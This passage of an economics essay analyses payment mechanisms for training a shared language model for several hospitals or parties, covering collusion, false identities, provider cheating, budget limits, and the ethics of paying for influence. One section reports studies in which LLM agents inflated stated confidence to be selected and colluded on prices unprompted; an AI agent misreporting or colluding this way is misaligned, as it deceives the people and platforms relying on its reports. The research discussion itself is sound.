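Adding parties doesn't help the provider collect a larger share of the model's value. A provider that adds parties would normally raise λ in proportion, because the total of the scores would otherwise outweigh the penalty. With 100 copies of A and 100 of B, and λ raised from 0.5 to 50, the trained model is the same as before. By the variance approximation, each copy of A pays about 0.0008 and each copy of B about 0.0002. The provider collects about 0.103 in total, while the model's total value to the parties grows from 1.6 to 159.

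Whatever the parties' preferences, if scores lie between 0 and 1, a party of one member pays at most 1/(8λ). If λ is a quarter of the number of parties, as here, the total can't exceed 0.5, however many parties there are. If the provider left λ at 0.5, the 200 parties would push the model to x almost every time, with or without any one of them, so the payments would be close to zero.

Yes-or-no projects are different, because a single party in a large group is rarely pivotal. Hellwig shows that the total surplus therefore becomes negligible as the group grows, so the failure to balance matters less. In a shared model with a scaled penalty, the total surplus remains, but each party's share of it shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

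So the provider needs another source of money for the training. A flat fee set in advance doesn't affect honesty, but a party can refuse to pay it. If parties that refuse can still use the model, A gains only 0.087 from taking part and B gains 0.018, so those are the highest fees the provider can charge on top of their payments. If the provider can deny them access, the fees could be as high as 0.700 for A and 0.787 for B.

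The provider also has to find out whether the model is worth training. Suppose training costs 6 and is worth 5 to one hospital and 4 to another. The VCG payments for this decision are 6 − 4 = 2 for the first hospital and 6 − 5 = 1 for the second. Both hospitals report honestly and the provider makes the right decision, but it recovers only half the cost.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, when each person's value for a yes is private and independent of the others'. They prove that, under mild conditions, the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows.

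Suppose each of many hospitals values a model at 1 or 3, with equal chances, and training costs 1.4 per hospital. The average value is 2, so the hospitals should train the model. But no single report has a noticeable effect on the decision, so a hospital with a value of 3 loses nothing by claiming 1. The provider therefore can't charge anyone more than 1, which leaves it short by 0.4 per hospital.

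Two features of language models soften this result. First, a provider can refuse access to hospitals that don't pay, while the builder of a clean-air scheme can't exclude anyone. If the provider charged 2.9 for access, half the hospitals would pay, bringing in an average of 1.45 per hospital and covering the cost. The other half would go without a model they value, even though sharing it with them would cost almost nothing extra. Second, the cost of a training run doesn't grow much with the number of hospitals, though the example assumes it grows in proportion. With enough hospitals, an equal share of a fixed cost falls below 1, which every hospital can afford.

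The theorem applies more directly to parties that the shared model would harm. A hospital that loses a summary style its doctors rely on may demand compensation before it agrees. The total compensation owed grows with the number of such hospitals, and every hospital then has a reason to claim such a loss.

### Who may keep the surplus

The provider can give the surplus to anyone whose report it doesn't use, as long as no party benefits from the recipient's income. The second condition is easy to break. If the hospitals jointly own the provider, its profits go back to them, which has the same effect as the equal split. The condition also fails if the provider uses this year's surplus to lower next year's fees, or gives it to a charity that one of the hospitals runs.

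An independent provider is the simplest recipient, and it could use the money to cover any training costs that the flat fees don't. It would then bear the risk of a shortfall, since it can't raise the fees after seeing the reports. But its income would come from charges for moving the model away from where the others want it, or away from the reference, so it may be tempted to inflate those charges.

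The people the distance penalty protects have a better claim to the payments than the provider does. In Soumalias and colleagues' advertising auction, they are the users, whose interests the reference model represents. The platform could use the advertisers' payments to lower the subscription price, and this would not affect the incentive to report honestly because users submit no scores. In the hospital example, the patients might have this claim, if the reference model represents their interests. If the reference is just the model the provider started from, the payments for moving away from it compensate nobody.

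If no suitable recipient exists, someone has to destroy the money. Cavallo describes how a group without a central authority could run his scheme, with members paying each other's rebates and publicly destroying the remainder. This requires that no member can block the outcome alone and that all but one can enforce it together. Under those conditions, following the rules is an equilibrium. A and B would have to destroy 0.061, more than they gained by reporting honestly.

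## How can the parties or the provider still cheat?

The affine-maximizer payment guarantees that a party can't gain by lying if it acts alone, the model is trained only once, and the provider follows its own rules. Real hospitals would probably know each other and retrain the model periodically, and they couldn't see how the provider calculated their bills.

### Allies who exaggerate together

Suppose three single-member parties share a model. Two are allies with party A's scores from the running example, 1 for response x and 0.4 for response y. The third has party B's scores, 0.7 and 1, and λ is 0.5 as before. If everyone reports honestly, the model gives x 85.8% of the time. Each ally pays 0.057 and has 0.858 left after paying.

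The allies then agree that both will report 0 for y. The model now gives x 96.8% of the time, but each ally's payment rises only to 0.061, so each ends up with 0.919. The payment rises so little because each ally pays for the distance between the final model and the one the other parties would have trained without it, and the other ally's lie has already moved that second model towards x.

The table gives ally 1's utility for each combination of reports:

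| | Ally 2 is honest | Ally 2 reports 0 for y |
|---|---|---|
| Ally 1 is honest | 0.858 | 0.926 |
| Ally 1 reports 0 for y | 0.845 | 0.919 |

Each ally does better by being honest in both columns, as the theorem guarantees, but both do better if they lie together than if they are both honest. An ally that breaks the agreement gains 0.006, which is probably too little to tempt a hospital that has to work with the other one next year. The third party loses 0.026 when the allies lie together.

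If the provider doesn't check sizes, the allies can get their way almost for free. When each claims ten members, the model gives x almost every time and each ally pays less than 0.00001. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) describes the same trick in a sale of two radio licences. One bidder offers $2 billion for the pair, and two others would each pay only $0.5 billion for a single licence. The two small bidders should lose, but if each bids $2 billion, each wins a licence and pays nothing, because its presence no longer appears to reduce what the others gain.

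Parties with opposite preferences can also collude by cancelling out their disagreement before they report. With honest reports, A pays 0.087 and B pays 0.019. If A reports (1, 0.7) and B claims to be indifferent, the provider trains the same model, but A pays 0.022 and B pays nothing. The only effect is that the two parties keep money they would otherwise have paid to somebody else.

*Bidder collusion* (2006) calls collusion "probably the most serious practical threat to revenue" in auctions. Bid rigging is illegal in the United States, but hospitals have good reasons to discuss what a shared model should do, so a provider could hardly forbid them to talk. If the provider knows about an alliance, it can bill the allies as one party. The two allies would then owe 0.272 together instead of 0.114, and honest reports would again be best for the pair. If the provider only suspects an alliance,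 it can keep all reports secret, so that neither ally can check whether the other kept the agreement. Secrecy won't stop allies who trust each other, and it makes the provider's own conduct harder to check.

### One party under several names

A party can also register under several names and coordinate their reports as an alliance would. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies this in online auctions, where a bidder can create another identity with just a new email address.

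With a shared model, the saving follows from the approximation pᵢ ≈ σ²/(2λ), where σ² is the variance of the party's scores multiplied by its size. Suppose the party splits its members equally among k names and reports its true scores under each. The provider adds up the scores, so the trained model stays the same. Each name has 1/k of the party's size, so its variance is σ²/k² and it pays about σ²/(2λk²). All k names together pay about

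k · σ²/(2λk²) = (1/k) · σ²/(2λ)

which is 1/k of the original bill.

The exact numbers are close to this. Suppose a hospital with four members and A's scores shares a model with a party of four that has B's scores, and λ is 2. The model gives x 64.6% of the time however the hospital registers:

| How the hospital registers | Payment per name | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| One party of four | 0.350 | 0.350 |
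| Two parties of two | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| Four parties of one | 0.021 | 0.085 |

Checking group sizes wouldn't catch this, because the total headcount is correct in every row. The provider would have to count each person only once and find out who controls each registered party. It could use ownership records to do this for hospitals, but it could hardly do so for anonymous users.

Even with perfect records, the bill depends on how the parties are organized. Four independent clinics with the same preferences would pay 0.085 in total, but 0.350 if they merged into one hospital. Ausubel and Milgrom find the same penalty on mergers in auctions. In one of their examples, two bidders should merge only if the merger adds more than $2 billion to the value of what they win.

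A registration fee would discourage false names, but it would have to be at least 0.177 to stop the hospital from registering as two parties. Each of the four independent clinics gains only 0.022 by reporting, so if clinics could use the model without reporting, a fee that high would lead these honest clinics to stop reporting.

Yokoo and colleagues give an auction example in which a bidder pays 12 for two items under one name but 10 under two names. They prove that no auction of several items can both prevent bidders from gaining by using false names and always give the items to the bidders who value them most. They also prove that VCG is safe from false names if a bidder adds less to the total value when more bidders are already present.

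That condition fails for a shared model when parties agree. A party with A's scores raises the provider's best achievable objective by 0.785 if it is the only party, and a second party with the same scores raises it by another 0.912. Disagreement has the opposite effect, since B adds 0.872 alone and only 0.787 after A. One party's false names naturally agree with each other, so the condition fails for them.

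### A provider that invents a rival

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, only the seller sees all the bids. If the winner bids 10 and the next bidder 8, the seller can claim that the second bid was 9.90, and the winner can't tell. Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the seller can't profit by breaking the rules in a way that bidders wouldn't notice. The sealed second-price auction isn't credible, and VCG payments generalize its pricing rule.

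A KL penalty gives the parties some protection against a dishonest provider. The formula that removes the need for extra training runs also gives a party's exact payment from the final model and the party's own scores. A can therefore check its bill by sampling responses from the deployed model, without seeing B's report. The provider can't simply lie about the model the others would have trained, because the bill would no longer match the deployed model.

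The provider can still invent a party and train the model for it. Suppose the only two real parties both have A's scores. With honest billing, the model gives x 91.7% of the time and the provider collects 0.077. If the provider adds an imaginary party that scores x at 0.1 and y at 1, the model gives x 64.6% of the time and the provider collects 0.175 from the real parties. Each real party ends up with 0.700 instead of 0.912, and both bills pass the check.

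When the provider chooses from a fixed list of models, a party can't check its bill this way, because many reports from the other parties lead to the same choice. In the earlier list of five models, the provider picks the one that gives x 75% of the time, and A pays 0.15. If the provider claims that B prefers y by 0.33 points instead of 0.3, it still picks that model, but A's bill rises to 0.165. So using a fixed list keeps the parties honest when training is inexact, but it also gives the provider more room to cheat.

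One remedy is for each party to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its report before training starts. An independent auditor can then compare the reports with the fingerprints, confirm that every party exists, and recalculate the bills. Ausubel and Milgrom point out that modern encryption can verify an auction's outcome without revealing the bids.

Proving cryptographically that the provider ran a particular training computation would be much harder. *The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reports that such proofs take 110 to 190 times as much work as the computation itself for each non-linear step of a neural network. That figure is for running a model once, and training involves far more steps. The thesis suggests verifying a random sample of the computation, which an auditor of training bills could also do.

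The provider would have less reason to inflate the bills if someone else received the money. But a provider that wants the model to behave a certain way might still invent a party to steer it, and that party would never have to pay for its influence.

### Bills that honest parties can't afford

The proof of truthfulness assumes quasi-linear utility, which doesn't allow for a party that runs out of money. Ausubel and Milgrom call this assumption "very restrictive" and think it may often fail in practice.

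Suppose A can spend at most 0.05. It would have to pay 0.087 if it reported honestly, so it has to understate its preference. If B reports honestly, the best report A can afford is about (1, 0.55). If B reports (0, 1), it is about (1, 0.46). A's best report now depends on what B reports, so A no longer has a dominant strategy.

A party can face this problem even when it could afford every payment it might owe. In another of Ausubel and Milgrom's licence auctions, a bidder has $1.2 billion to spend and values one licence at $1 billion and two at $2 billion. If it bid honestly, it would owe $0.8 billion whether it won one licence or two. But if its bids can't exceed its budget, it can't bid $2 billion for the pair, and its best bid depends on what a rival does.

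With a shared model, the provider can solve the problem by requiring deposits. Before seeing any reports, it sets each party's weight k low enough that the party's largest possible bill is no more than its deposit. With a KL penalty and scores between 0 and 1, a party of size wᵢ and weight k never owes more than k·wᵢ²/(8λ). A deposit of 0.05 therefore gives A a weight of 0.2.

Honesty is then A's best choice again, but A has much less influence. The model gives x only 41% of the time, compared with 57% if A understates its preference and spends its whole budget. A pays only 0.017, because the weight must be set to protect A against the worst case. Deposits also let richer parties buy more influence.

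### Training that happens every year

In Sun and colleagues' payment rule, the provider charges each party once. But if the provider retrains the model every year, an honest report this year can cost a party money next year.

Suppose the provider restarts from the original reference model each year and can charge a participation fee. If A reports honestly in the first year, the provider learns that A gains 0.087 by taking part and can charge almost that much in the second year. If A instead reports (1, 0.7), it loses 0.022 in the first year, but the provider concludes that A gains only 0.022 by taking part. A's second-year fee is then 0.066 lower, so A is 0.044 better off over the two years.

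Economists have raised the same worry about VCG auctions. Ausubel and Milgrom cite Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn, who argued in 1990 that bidders may hide their true values for fear that others will later use this information against them. Governments have also faced public anger when a winning bidder paid far less than it had bid. Ausubel and Milgrom don't consider the worry decisive, because many people give their maximum bids to eBay's and Google's automatic bidding systems. The provider could reassure the parties by setting several years' fees before it sees any reports.

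A party can also gain by exaggerating if each year's training starts from the previous year's model, because its influence then lasts beyond the year it paid for. If A and B are both honest in both years, A gets 0.700 in the first year and 0.785 in the second. If A exaggerates to (1, 0) in the first year only, it gets 0.671 and then 0.878, a total gain of 0.063.

The provider can prevent this by returning to the original reference model each time, which discards the earlier training. It could also charge parties for the later effects of their reports. The dynamic pivot mechanism, which Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published in 2010, extends VCG to repeated decisions by including the future losses that a participant's report causes others. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under this mechanism but not a dominant strategy.

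### Agents that report on a party's behalf

A hospital might have an AI agent fill in its report. Dongxin Guo claims to prove that VCG fails for agents built on language models, because a model's preference between two outcomes may reverse when the prompt changes. According to the thesis, some set of prompts therefore always exists for which an agent does better by lying.

The proof appears to contain a sign error. It defines an agent's payment as the others' total value with the agent present minus their total value without it, which is how much the agent helps them. VCG instead charges an agent for how much it harms the others.

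Suppose an agent's prompt makes it prefer a to b by 1, and the others together prefer a by 1.5. An honest report leads to a. If the agent lies to get b, it loses 1 in value. Under the thesis's formula it also pays 1.5 less, so it gains 0.5 overall, but under VCG it pays 1.5 more, so it loses 2.5 overall.

With the sign corrected, the agent would gain from the lie only if the others preferred b by more than the agent prefers a. But then b would have the higher total value, and an honest report would already lead to b. Ausubel and Milgrom's proof of truthfulness works for any values an agent might have, including values that a prompt produced.

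So VCG still works for any fixed prompt, and the thesis instead calls into question the idea that an agent has one true preference. If the agent works for a hospital, this doesn't matter much, because the hospital's preferences are the ones that count. The payment gives the hospital a reason to write the prompt that best conveys its true scores, and a slightly wrong prompt does it little harm. The hospital should be careful, though, about letting the provider word the questions its agent answers, since the wording could change the scores.

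If the agent works for nobody and its preferences depend on the prompt, it isn't clear what an honest report would be, and no payment rule can fix that. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead, in which the worst outcome of honesty at each step is at least as good as the best outcome of lying. But the thesis's guarantee for these mechanisms applies only if changing the prompt shifts the agent's values by at most 5% of the smallest margin between honesty and lying, so it also relies on the agent having nearly fixed preferences.

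*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how agents respond to payments. In its experiments, agents stated how confident they were that their contribution was relevant, and a platform selected the most confident ones. When selection brought a benefit, agents raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the agents that could get selected by exaggerating, 95.8% did so.

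Zhou and colleagues' remedy cancels the benefit of being selected, adds a VCG charge, and scores agents on random checks of whether their contributions were relevant. They also gave the agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. With the tool, the average gap between an agent's report and its original belief was 0.014, compared with 0.325 when the mechanism only scored accuracy and didn't cancel the benefit. Removing the VCG charge reduced the gap to 0.007 but raised the share of agents who got selected by exaggerating from 0.8% to 2.1%.

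Because the tool listed the payoffs, these results don't show that agents would work out that honesty gives them a higher payoff. The checks work only for claims that someone can verify, not for matters of taste. Zhou and colleagues also assume that an agent cares only about the current round and gets no benefits the platform doesn't know about, which leaves out repeated training and side deals between parties.

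Agents may also collude without being told to. Guo cites research by Fish and colleagues in which agents did so by setting prices above the competitive level. If several hospitals used agents built on the same language model, the agents might all exaggerate in the same way, and the hospitals would get some of the benefits of an alliance without forming one. A provider would not detect this by looking for signs of contact between the hospitals.

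## Should money decide how much a party's values count?

Even if nobody cheats and every bill is correct, affine-maximizer payments give more influence to parties that are willing to pay more. Many people think this is the wrong way to decide how a shared model behaves. *Impartiality and Democracy*, a paper on vote trading, separates two easily confused objections. One is that the poor lose political power when votes can be sold. The other is that selling a vote is wrong in itself, even between people of equal wealth. A remedy for the first objection may not address the second.

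### A mild wish against an urgent need

A large private hospital and a small rural clinic share a model that can write discharge summaries in style x or style y. For the hospital's patients, x does 1 unit more good than y. For the clinic's patients, y does 4 units more good than x. The hospital has money to spare, so it would have to give up €10,000 before its patients lost a unit of good elsewhere, while the clinic's patients lose a unit for every €1,000 the clinic gives up. Measured in money, the hospital's weaker preference for x is worth €10,000 and the clinic's stronger preference for y is worth €4,000.

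The reference model uses each style half the time, and λ is €5,000. The table compares the usual payments with a version in which the provider gives the hospital a weight of 0.1, to reflect how little a euro matters to it:

| | Values counted in money | Values weighted by need |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of style x | 77% | 35% |
| Hospital pays | €2,224 | €224 |
| Clinic pays | €244 | €386 |
| Total good done, before payments | 1.69 | 2.94 |

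In the first column, giving up €244 deprives the clinic's patients of 0.24 units of good, and giving up €2,224 deprives the hospital's patients of 0.22. The clinic's patients lose more, yet the clinic gets a model that mostly writes in the other style. The mechanism is working as designed, but the sum of money values that it maximizes matches the total good only if a euro does the same good everywhere.

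### Weights set by need

The second column corrects the problem, but the provider has to know how much a euro matters to each party, and the payments can't make the parties report that truthfully. If the provider asked, the hospital would gain about €2,100 by claiming to be poor, since it would get the first column's model at the first column's price. The provider would need audited accounts, and the hospital could still report through a subsidiary with an empty bank account.

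Accounts also don't show how much good a euro does. One convention makes the value of an extra euro inversely proportional to wealth, so a party ten times as rich gets a tenth of the weight. A gentler convention divides by the square root of wealth, which would give the hospital a weight of 0.32 and make the model choose x 46% of the time instead of 35%. Measurement can't settle which convention is right, because whoever sets the weights is judging, for everybody, how much the needs of the rich and the poor should count.

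### Equal budgets of tokens

If the provider gave every party the same number of tokens and charged the payments in tokens instead of money, the proof of truthfulness would fail for any party with no other use for its tokens. The proof requires a party to lose something when it pays, and such a party loses nothing. In the running example, party A will exaggerate if it holds the 0.211 tokens that the exaggerated report (1, 0) costs and has no other use for them.

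Tokens become worth saving if one budget has to last for many separate training decisions. Let μ be the value to a party of having one more token. For each decision, the party ranks its possible reports by v − μp, where v is the value it places on the resulting model and p is its payment in tokens. Dividing by μ doesn't change the ranking, so the party can equally use v/μ − p, which is an ordinary quasi-linear utility with every score divided by μ. By the usual proof, the party's best report is its true scores divided by μ.

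The party reports honestly which decisions matter more to it than others, but the size of its budget sets the overall scale of its report. A clinic that cares ten times as much as another about every decision has a μ ten times as high, so the two file identical reports. Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth, but also any extra weight for a party with more at stake in every decision. Exact truthfulness is also lost, because μ depends on the prices that the other parties' reports create, so each party has to guess what the others will do. If parties can sell tokens to each other, wealthier parties can again buy more influence.

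A Lindahl equilibrium is an older way to give everyone equal purchasing power over a shared good. Each participant has the same income in tokens and faces personal prices, which adjust until everyone wants to buy the same outcome. Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, extend the idea to voters who can only rank the options. They judge fairness by the core, in which no group could use its proportional share of the budget to get something all its members prefer. An outcome in the core may not exist, but they prove that an approximate one always does, within a factor of 6.24, where the previous best was 32. They mention statements written by a language model as one application, with the length of the text as the budget. The guarantee is still loose, since up to 62% of voters could prefer an alternative statement that uses a tenth of the allowed length.

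The equilibrium doesn't ensure honest reports either. When each party's value is its average score and there is no distance penalty, the equilibrium is the model with the highest product of the parties' values. This is the Nash rule, which no payments can make truthful. Suppose one party scores outputs x and y at 1 and 0.4, and the other scores them at 0.4 and 1. With honest reports, the model writes each output half the time and each party gets 0.7. If the first party instead reports a score of 0 for y, the model writes x 83% of the time, and the first party gets 0.9 while the other gets 0.5.

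### Paying for votes by the square

Quadratic voting lets people buy influence but makes each additional vote more expensive. Each person can buy votes on a yes-or-no question, v votes cost v², and the side with more votes wins. Posner and Weyl (2015) propose it for democratic politics in *Voting Squared*. They argue that one person, one vote gives everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome but fails to give proportional weight to people with stronger interests, which leads to the tyranny of the majority. They disclose in the paper that they founded a company that hoped to sell the method.

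Under a square price, a voter who has bought v votes pays about 2v for one more. A voter who values winning at u, and thinks each extra vote has a chance c of tipping the result, buys votes until 2v = c·u, so the number of votes is proportional to u. In the garden bench example, if c is 0.1 for all three neighbours, Ana, who gains 30 euros from the bench, buys 1.5 votes for it. Ben and Chloe buy 0.5 and 0.6 against it, so the bench wins by 1.5 to 1.1. Assuming the same c for everybody is doubtful with three neighbours but more reasonable in a large electorate.

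While a party's influence is modest, its affine-maximizer payment also grows roughly with the square of that influence, so most of the arguments for and against quadratic voting apply.

Critics of quadratic voting point out that it measures how much people are willing to pay, not how much they care. If Ana is poorer than her neighbours, so that each euro matters twice as much to her, she will pay only 15 euros for the same pleasure. The bench then loses by 1.1 votes to 0.75. How much this matters depends on whether rich and poor people want different things. If opinions are spread the same way in both groups, the extra votes of the rich go to both sides in the right proportions, and quadratic voting still picks the option that does the most good.

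Quadratic voting can pick the worse option when rich and poor users want different things. Suppose 20% of users are rich and want x, 80% are poor and want y, and a euro matters ten times as much to the poor. Each rich user's stake in the decision, measured in welfare, is 1. If each poor user's stake is below 0.25, x does more good in total, and quadratic voting picks x while majority voting picks y. Between 0.25 and 2.5, y does more good, but quadratic voting still picks x, so majority voting does better. Above 2.5, both methods pick y.

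Economists' standard defense of quadratic voting is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Critics reply that nobody has to pay the compensation. A second vote on whether to pay it would end in deadlock, because a €1,000 transfer is worth as much to those who would receive it as it costs those who would give it. Under affine-maximizer payments the winners do pay, but giving all the money to the losing parties would tempt them to lie.

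The critics also object on grounds that don't depend on outcomes. They believe a major public decision is legitimate only if citizens have an equal opportunity to influence it. The critics accept Ana buying more votes than Ben if the two are equally rich, because Ben could have done the same at the same sacrifice. But when wealth is unequal, poor citizens have less opportunity, and if votes cost more than they can spare, the result is close to taking away their right to vote.

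Supporters of paying for influence answer that the rich already have more influence, through lobbying and donations, and that an open price might replace some of that influence. Similarly, without payments, influence over a shared model may go to whoever exaggerates best or knows the engineers. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares payments with an ideal process, but it would take evidence to show that a price replaces private influence instead of adding to it.

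### Whether influence is the kind of thing to sell

Elizabeth Anderson helped shape the objection that some goods should stay off the market even when the buyers are equals. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that markets respond to what people want regardless of why they want it, and that political goods call for reasons that citizens can offer one another. One hospital might want plain summaries because patients read them, while another might want technical summaries because patients can't spot errors in them. If both would pay the same amount, the payment rule gives both preferences the same weight.

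Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), distinguishes the objection that a market is unfair, which equal wealth would answer, from the objection that it is corrupting, which would remain. He argues that citizens may not sell their votes because a vote is a public responsibility, not private property. Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), objects to the conditions of particular markets. She asks whether the participants know what they are agreeing to, whether some are desperate, and whether the market does serious harm, including to people's ability to deal with each other as equals.

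Selling a vote in a political election is a crime throughout the United States. In *Vote Buying* (2000), the legal scholar Richard Hasen gives three reasons for the ban. The poor are more likely to sell, buyers can use the power they purchase to enrich themselves at everyone's expense, and votes arguably belong to the community, so individuals have no right to sell them.

Affine-maximizer payments answer the second objection well. Suppose a project would earn a company €50,000 and cost each of 1,001 voters €100. Any one voter is unlikely to decide the result, so each might sell a vote for €1, and the company could buy a majority of 501 votes for €501. Under VCG payments, the company would owe the €100,100 that the voters would lose, so it would give up the project. No party sells its influence under these payments either, because each party's report counts in full whatever the others pay.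 The objections based on equality and community ownership remain.

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski defend markets against objections of this kind in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). They hold that if people may do something for free, they may also do it for money. If a sale is wrong, they argue, either the act would be wrong without the money or the sale has a flaw that a better design could remove. They think the idea that money degrades certain goods is mostly a matter of custom. On this view, a department that may argue for its preferred style in a meeting may also pay for it. An opponent can accept the principle for single acts and still object to the result because, unlike paying, arguing in a meeting doesn't give a department an advantage in proportion to its budget.

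A defender of the payments can also reply that they are closer to a pollution tax than to a price for authority, because each party pays for the loss it causes. This is the best moral case for the payments, but one weakness is that parties who agree with each other still pay for moving the model away from the reference. That is a charge for harm only if moving the model harms someone.

The other weakness is that a charge for harm lets any party override the others if it pays. The law treats accidental damage to a car this way, requiring only payment for the repair, but someone who wants to cross a neighbour's garden usually needs the owner's permission. Letting a party pay to override the others seems acceptable for the tone of a summary. It seems much less acceptable if the party wants the model to mislead the other hospitals' patients, and a larger charge wouldn't make it acceptable.

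### Departments, hospitals and the public

Most of these objections are weaker when the parties are departments of one firm. The departments spend money that belongs to the same owners, so a charge only moves figures between internal accounts. A department usually has a large budget because senior managers decided that it matters, and those managers can overrule the mechanism. The law also tolerates trade in influence more readily within companies than in politics. Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and in 1982 a Delaware court held that buying shareholder votes is not always illegal. The practical problem inside a firm is that a manager who spends the firm's money gives up little personally, so the charge may not discourage exaggeration.

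A model that the public uses is at the other extreme. Users who dislike it may have no good alternative, particularly if a school or government office has adopted it. Even when each answer is trivial, a slant across millions of them can affect what people believe about public questions. Satz's concern for equal standing and the demand for equal opportunity for influence both apply here. The wealth objection is also strongest here, because a rich party's payment would buy influence over people who had no part in the deal.

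Five hospitals that share a model lie in between, and American law has dealt with a similar case. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that gave landowners votes in a water storage district in proportion to the value of their land, and none to residents without land. The majority reasoned that the district had a narrow purpose and that its costs fell on the landowners. Justice Douglas, dissenting, wrote that one company had enough votes to elect a majority of the board, and that during a flood the board declined to divert water onto a lake bed the company farmed.

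Whether hospitals should be able to pay for influence over a shared model may depend on who bears the consequences. When the hospitals pay for the model and its style mainly affects their own staff, letting them pay for influence is no stranger than letting landowners pay for a canal. But when the model's summaries go to patients, the hospitals are making decisions for people outside the arrangement.

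### People who never file a report

Affine-maximizer payments account only for harm to those who report. Patients, students and customers usually don't report, so a party can change the model to their disadvantage and pay nothing, unless the distance from the reference model happens to reflect their interests.

The provider can add a fixed score to the objective on patients' behalf without weakening the parties' incentive to be honest. In the running example, giving patients a score of 0 for x and 1 for y, with the same weight as one party, cuts the chance of x from 64.6% to 19.8%. But the provider then decides what patients want and how much that counts, and the payments don't test whether its decisions are right. A provider that wants to please its paying customers will be tempted to choose a small weight.

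Asking a random panel of patients would be better. Charging sick people for their opinions would be indefensible, but a flat fee like the one for annotators would ensure they never lose money. They would need to know that the fee doesn't depend on which style they prefer, and someone would have to fund it.

The panel still can't speak for people the model affects in ways nobody foresaw. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, compare a reward model to an incomplete contract, an agreement that leaves many situations uncovered. A reward model reflects people's values only in the scenarios that designers or annotators supplied, and it may fail in others. Stanczak and colleagues argue for continuing participation by the people affected, instead of a single attempt to specify what everyone wants. Likewise, a bill covers only the effects that somebody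 scored at the time. A provider therefore also owes people who don't report a way to complain later and the power to have the model changed, which no charge collected in advance can replace.

### Whether a price drives out a sense of duty

Payments might also change why parties are honest. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pickups at those six centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. A common interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but the fine led them to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

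A Swiss survey found a similar effect on a public decision. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee reported in 1997 that 51% of the residents they asked would accept a nuclear waste store near their village. When the question included yearly compensation, only 25% said yes.

Later work gives a mixed picture:

- **Blood donation.** In a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008), offering about $7 cut the share of women willing to become donors from 52% to 30%, with no clear effect on men. The drop disappeared when people could give the money to charity. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2012) found that rewards at American Red Cross blood drives did bring in more donors.
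- **Hospital discharges.** Tor Helge Holmås and colleagues (2010) found that patients in Norway stayed in hospital longer where the authorities responsible for their next place of care faced fines for delays.
- **Small payments for effort.** Gneezy and Rustichini also found that students solved fewer problems for a tiny reward per answer than for none, about 23 against 28 out of 50. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) tested the idea on nearly 10,000 online workers who pressed two keys in turn. Workers scored 1,521 points on average without extra pay and 1,883 with a tiny payment, so the small reward helped.

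A price can weaken a moral motive, but it doesn't always. It seems most likely to do so when people see the task as a duty. The Norwegian result is the most relevant to hospitals that share a model, because it involved organizations. None of these studies is about reporting preferences to an AI provider.

Defenders of the payments can argue that the day-care fine was too low, and that a party's lack of guilt doesn't matter if it pays the full cost of its influence. But a party loses almost nothing by misreporting its scores slightly. A sense of duty might prevent even that, so if payments replace that sense of duty, small lies could become more common than they were when reporting was free.

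### What the laboratories say about paid influence

AI companies have had to take a public position on paid influence because of advertising. In February 2026, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", and listed the independence of answers among the things that "will always remain true". It labels ads as sponsored, keeps them apart from the answer, and gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. People on the Free and Go plans see ads, while subscribers to the more expensive plans do not.

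OpenAI's system design fits this promise. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI selects ads separately from the system that writes replies, so that a fault in the ad service doesn't delay an answer. The reason is technical rather than ethical, but the separation also makes it harder for an ad to affect a reply by accident.

Other rules have changed quickly. In February OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that by August the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its ad rules four times since March. The two positions may be compatible, since OpenAI could accept a health advertiser without placing its ads beside conversations about illness.

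A smaller change bears more directly on paid influence. On its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, OpenAI used to tell users that ChatGPT selected products independently and that the results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". It removed those words in November. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships*, the page now reads, "Product results are not ads; how products and merchants are selected is described below." OpenAI then lists factors such as price, reviews, product data and availability, and payment isn't among them.

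AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* gives what it calls the cynical reading, that OpenAI is making room for marketing deals to affect recommendations outside official ads. After the change, such a deal would no longer contradict the help page, although it might still contradict the promise about answers. The change doesn't show that any such deal exists. AdExchanger adds that Amazon already lets brands pay to affect AI search results through a product called Conversational Briefs, while AI companies still hesitate to sell that kind of influence.

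Other statements are similar to OpenAI's February promise. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, listed revenue for the company among the goals that models must not pursue for their own sake.

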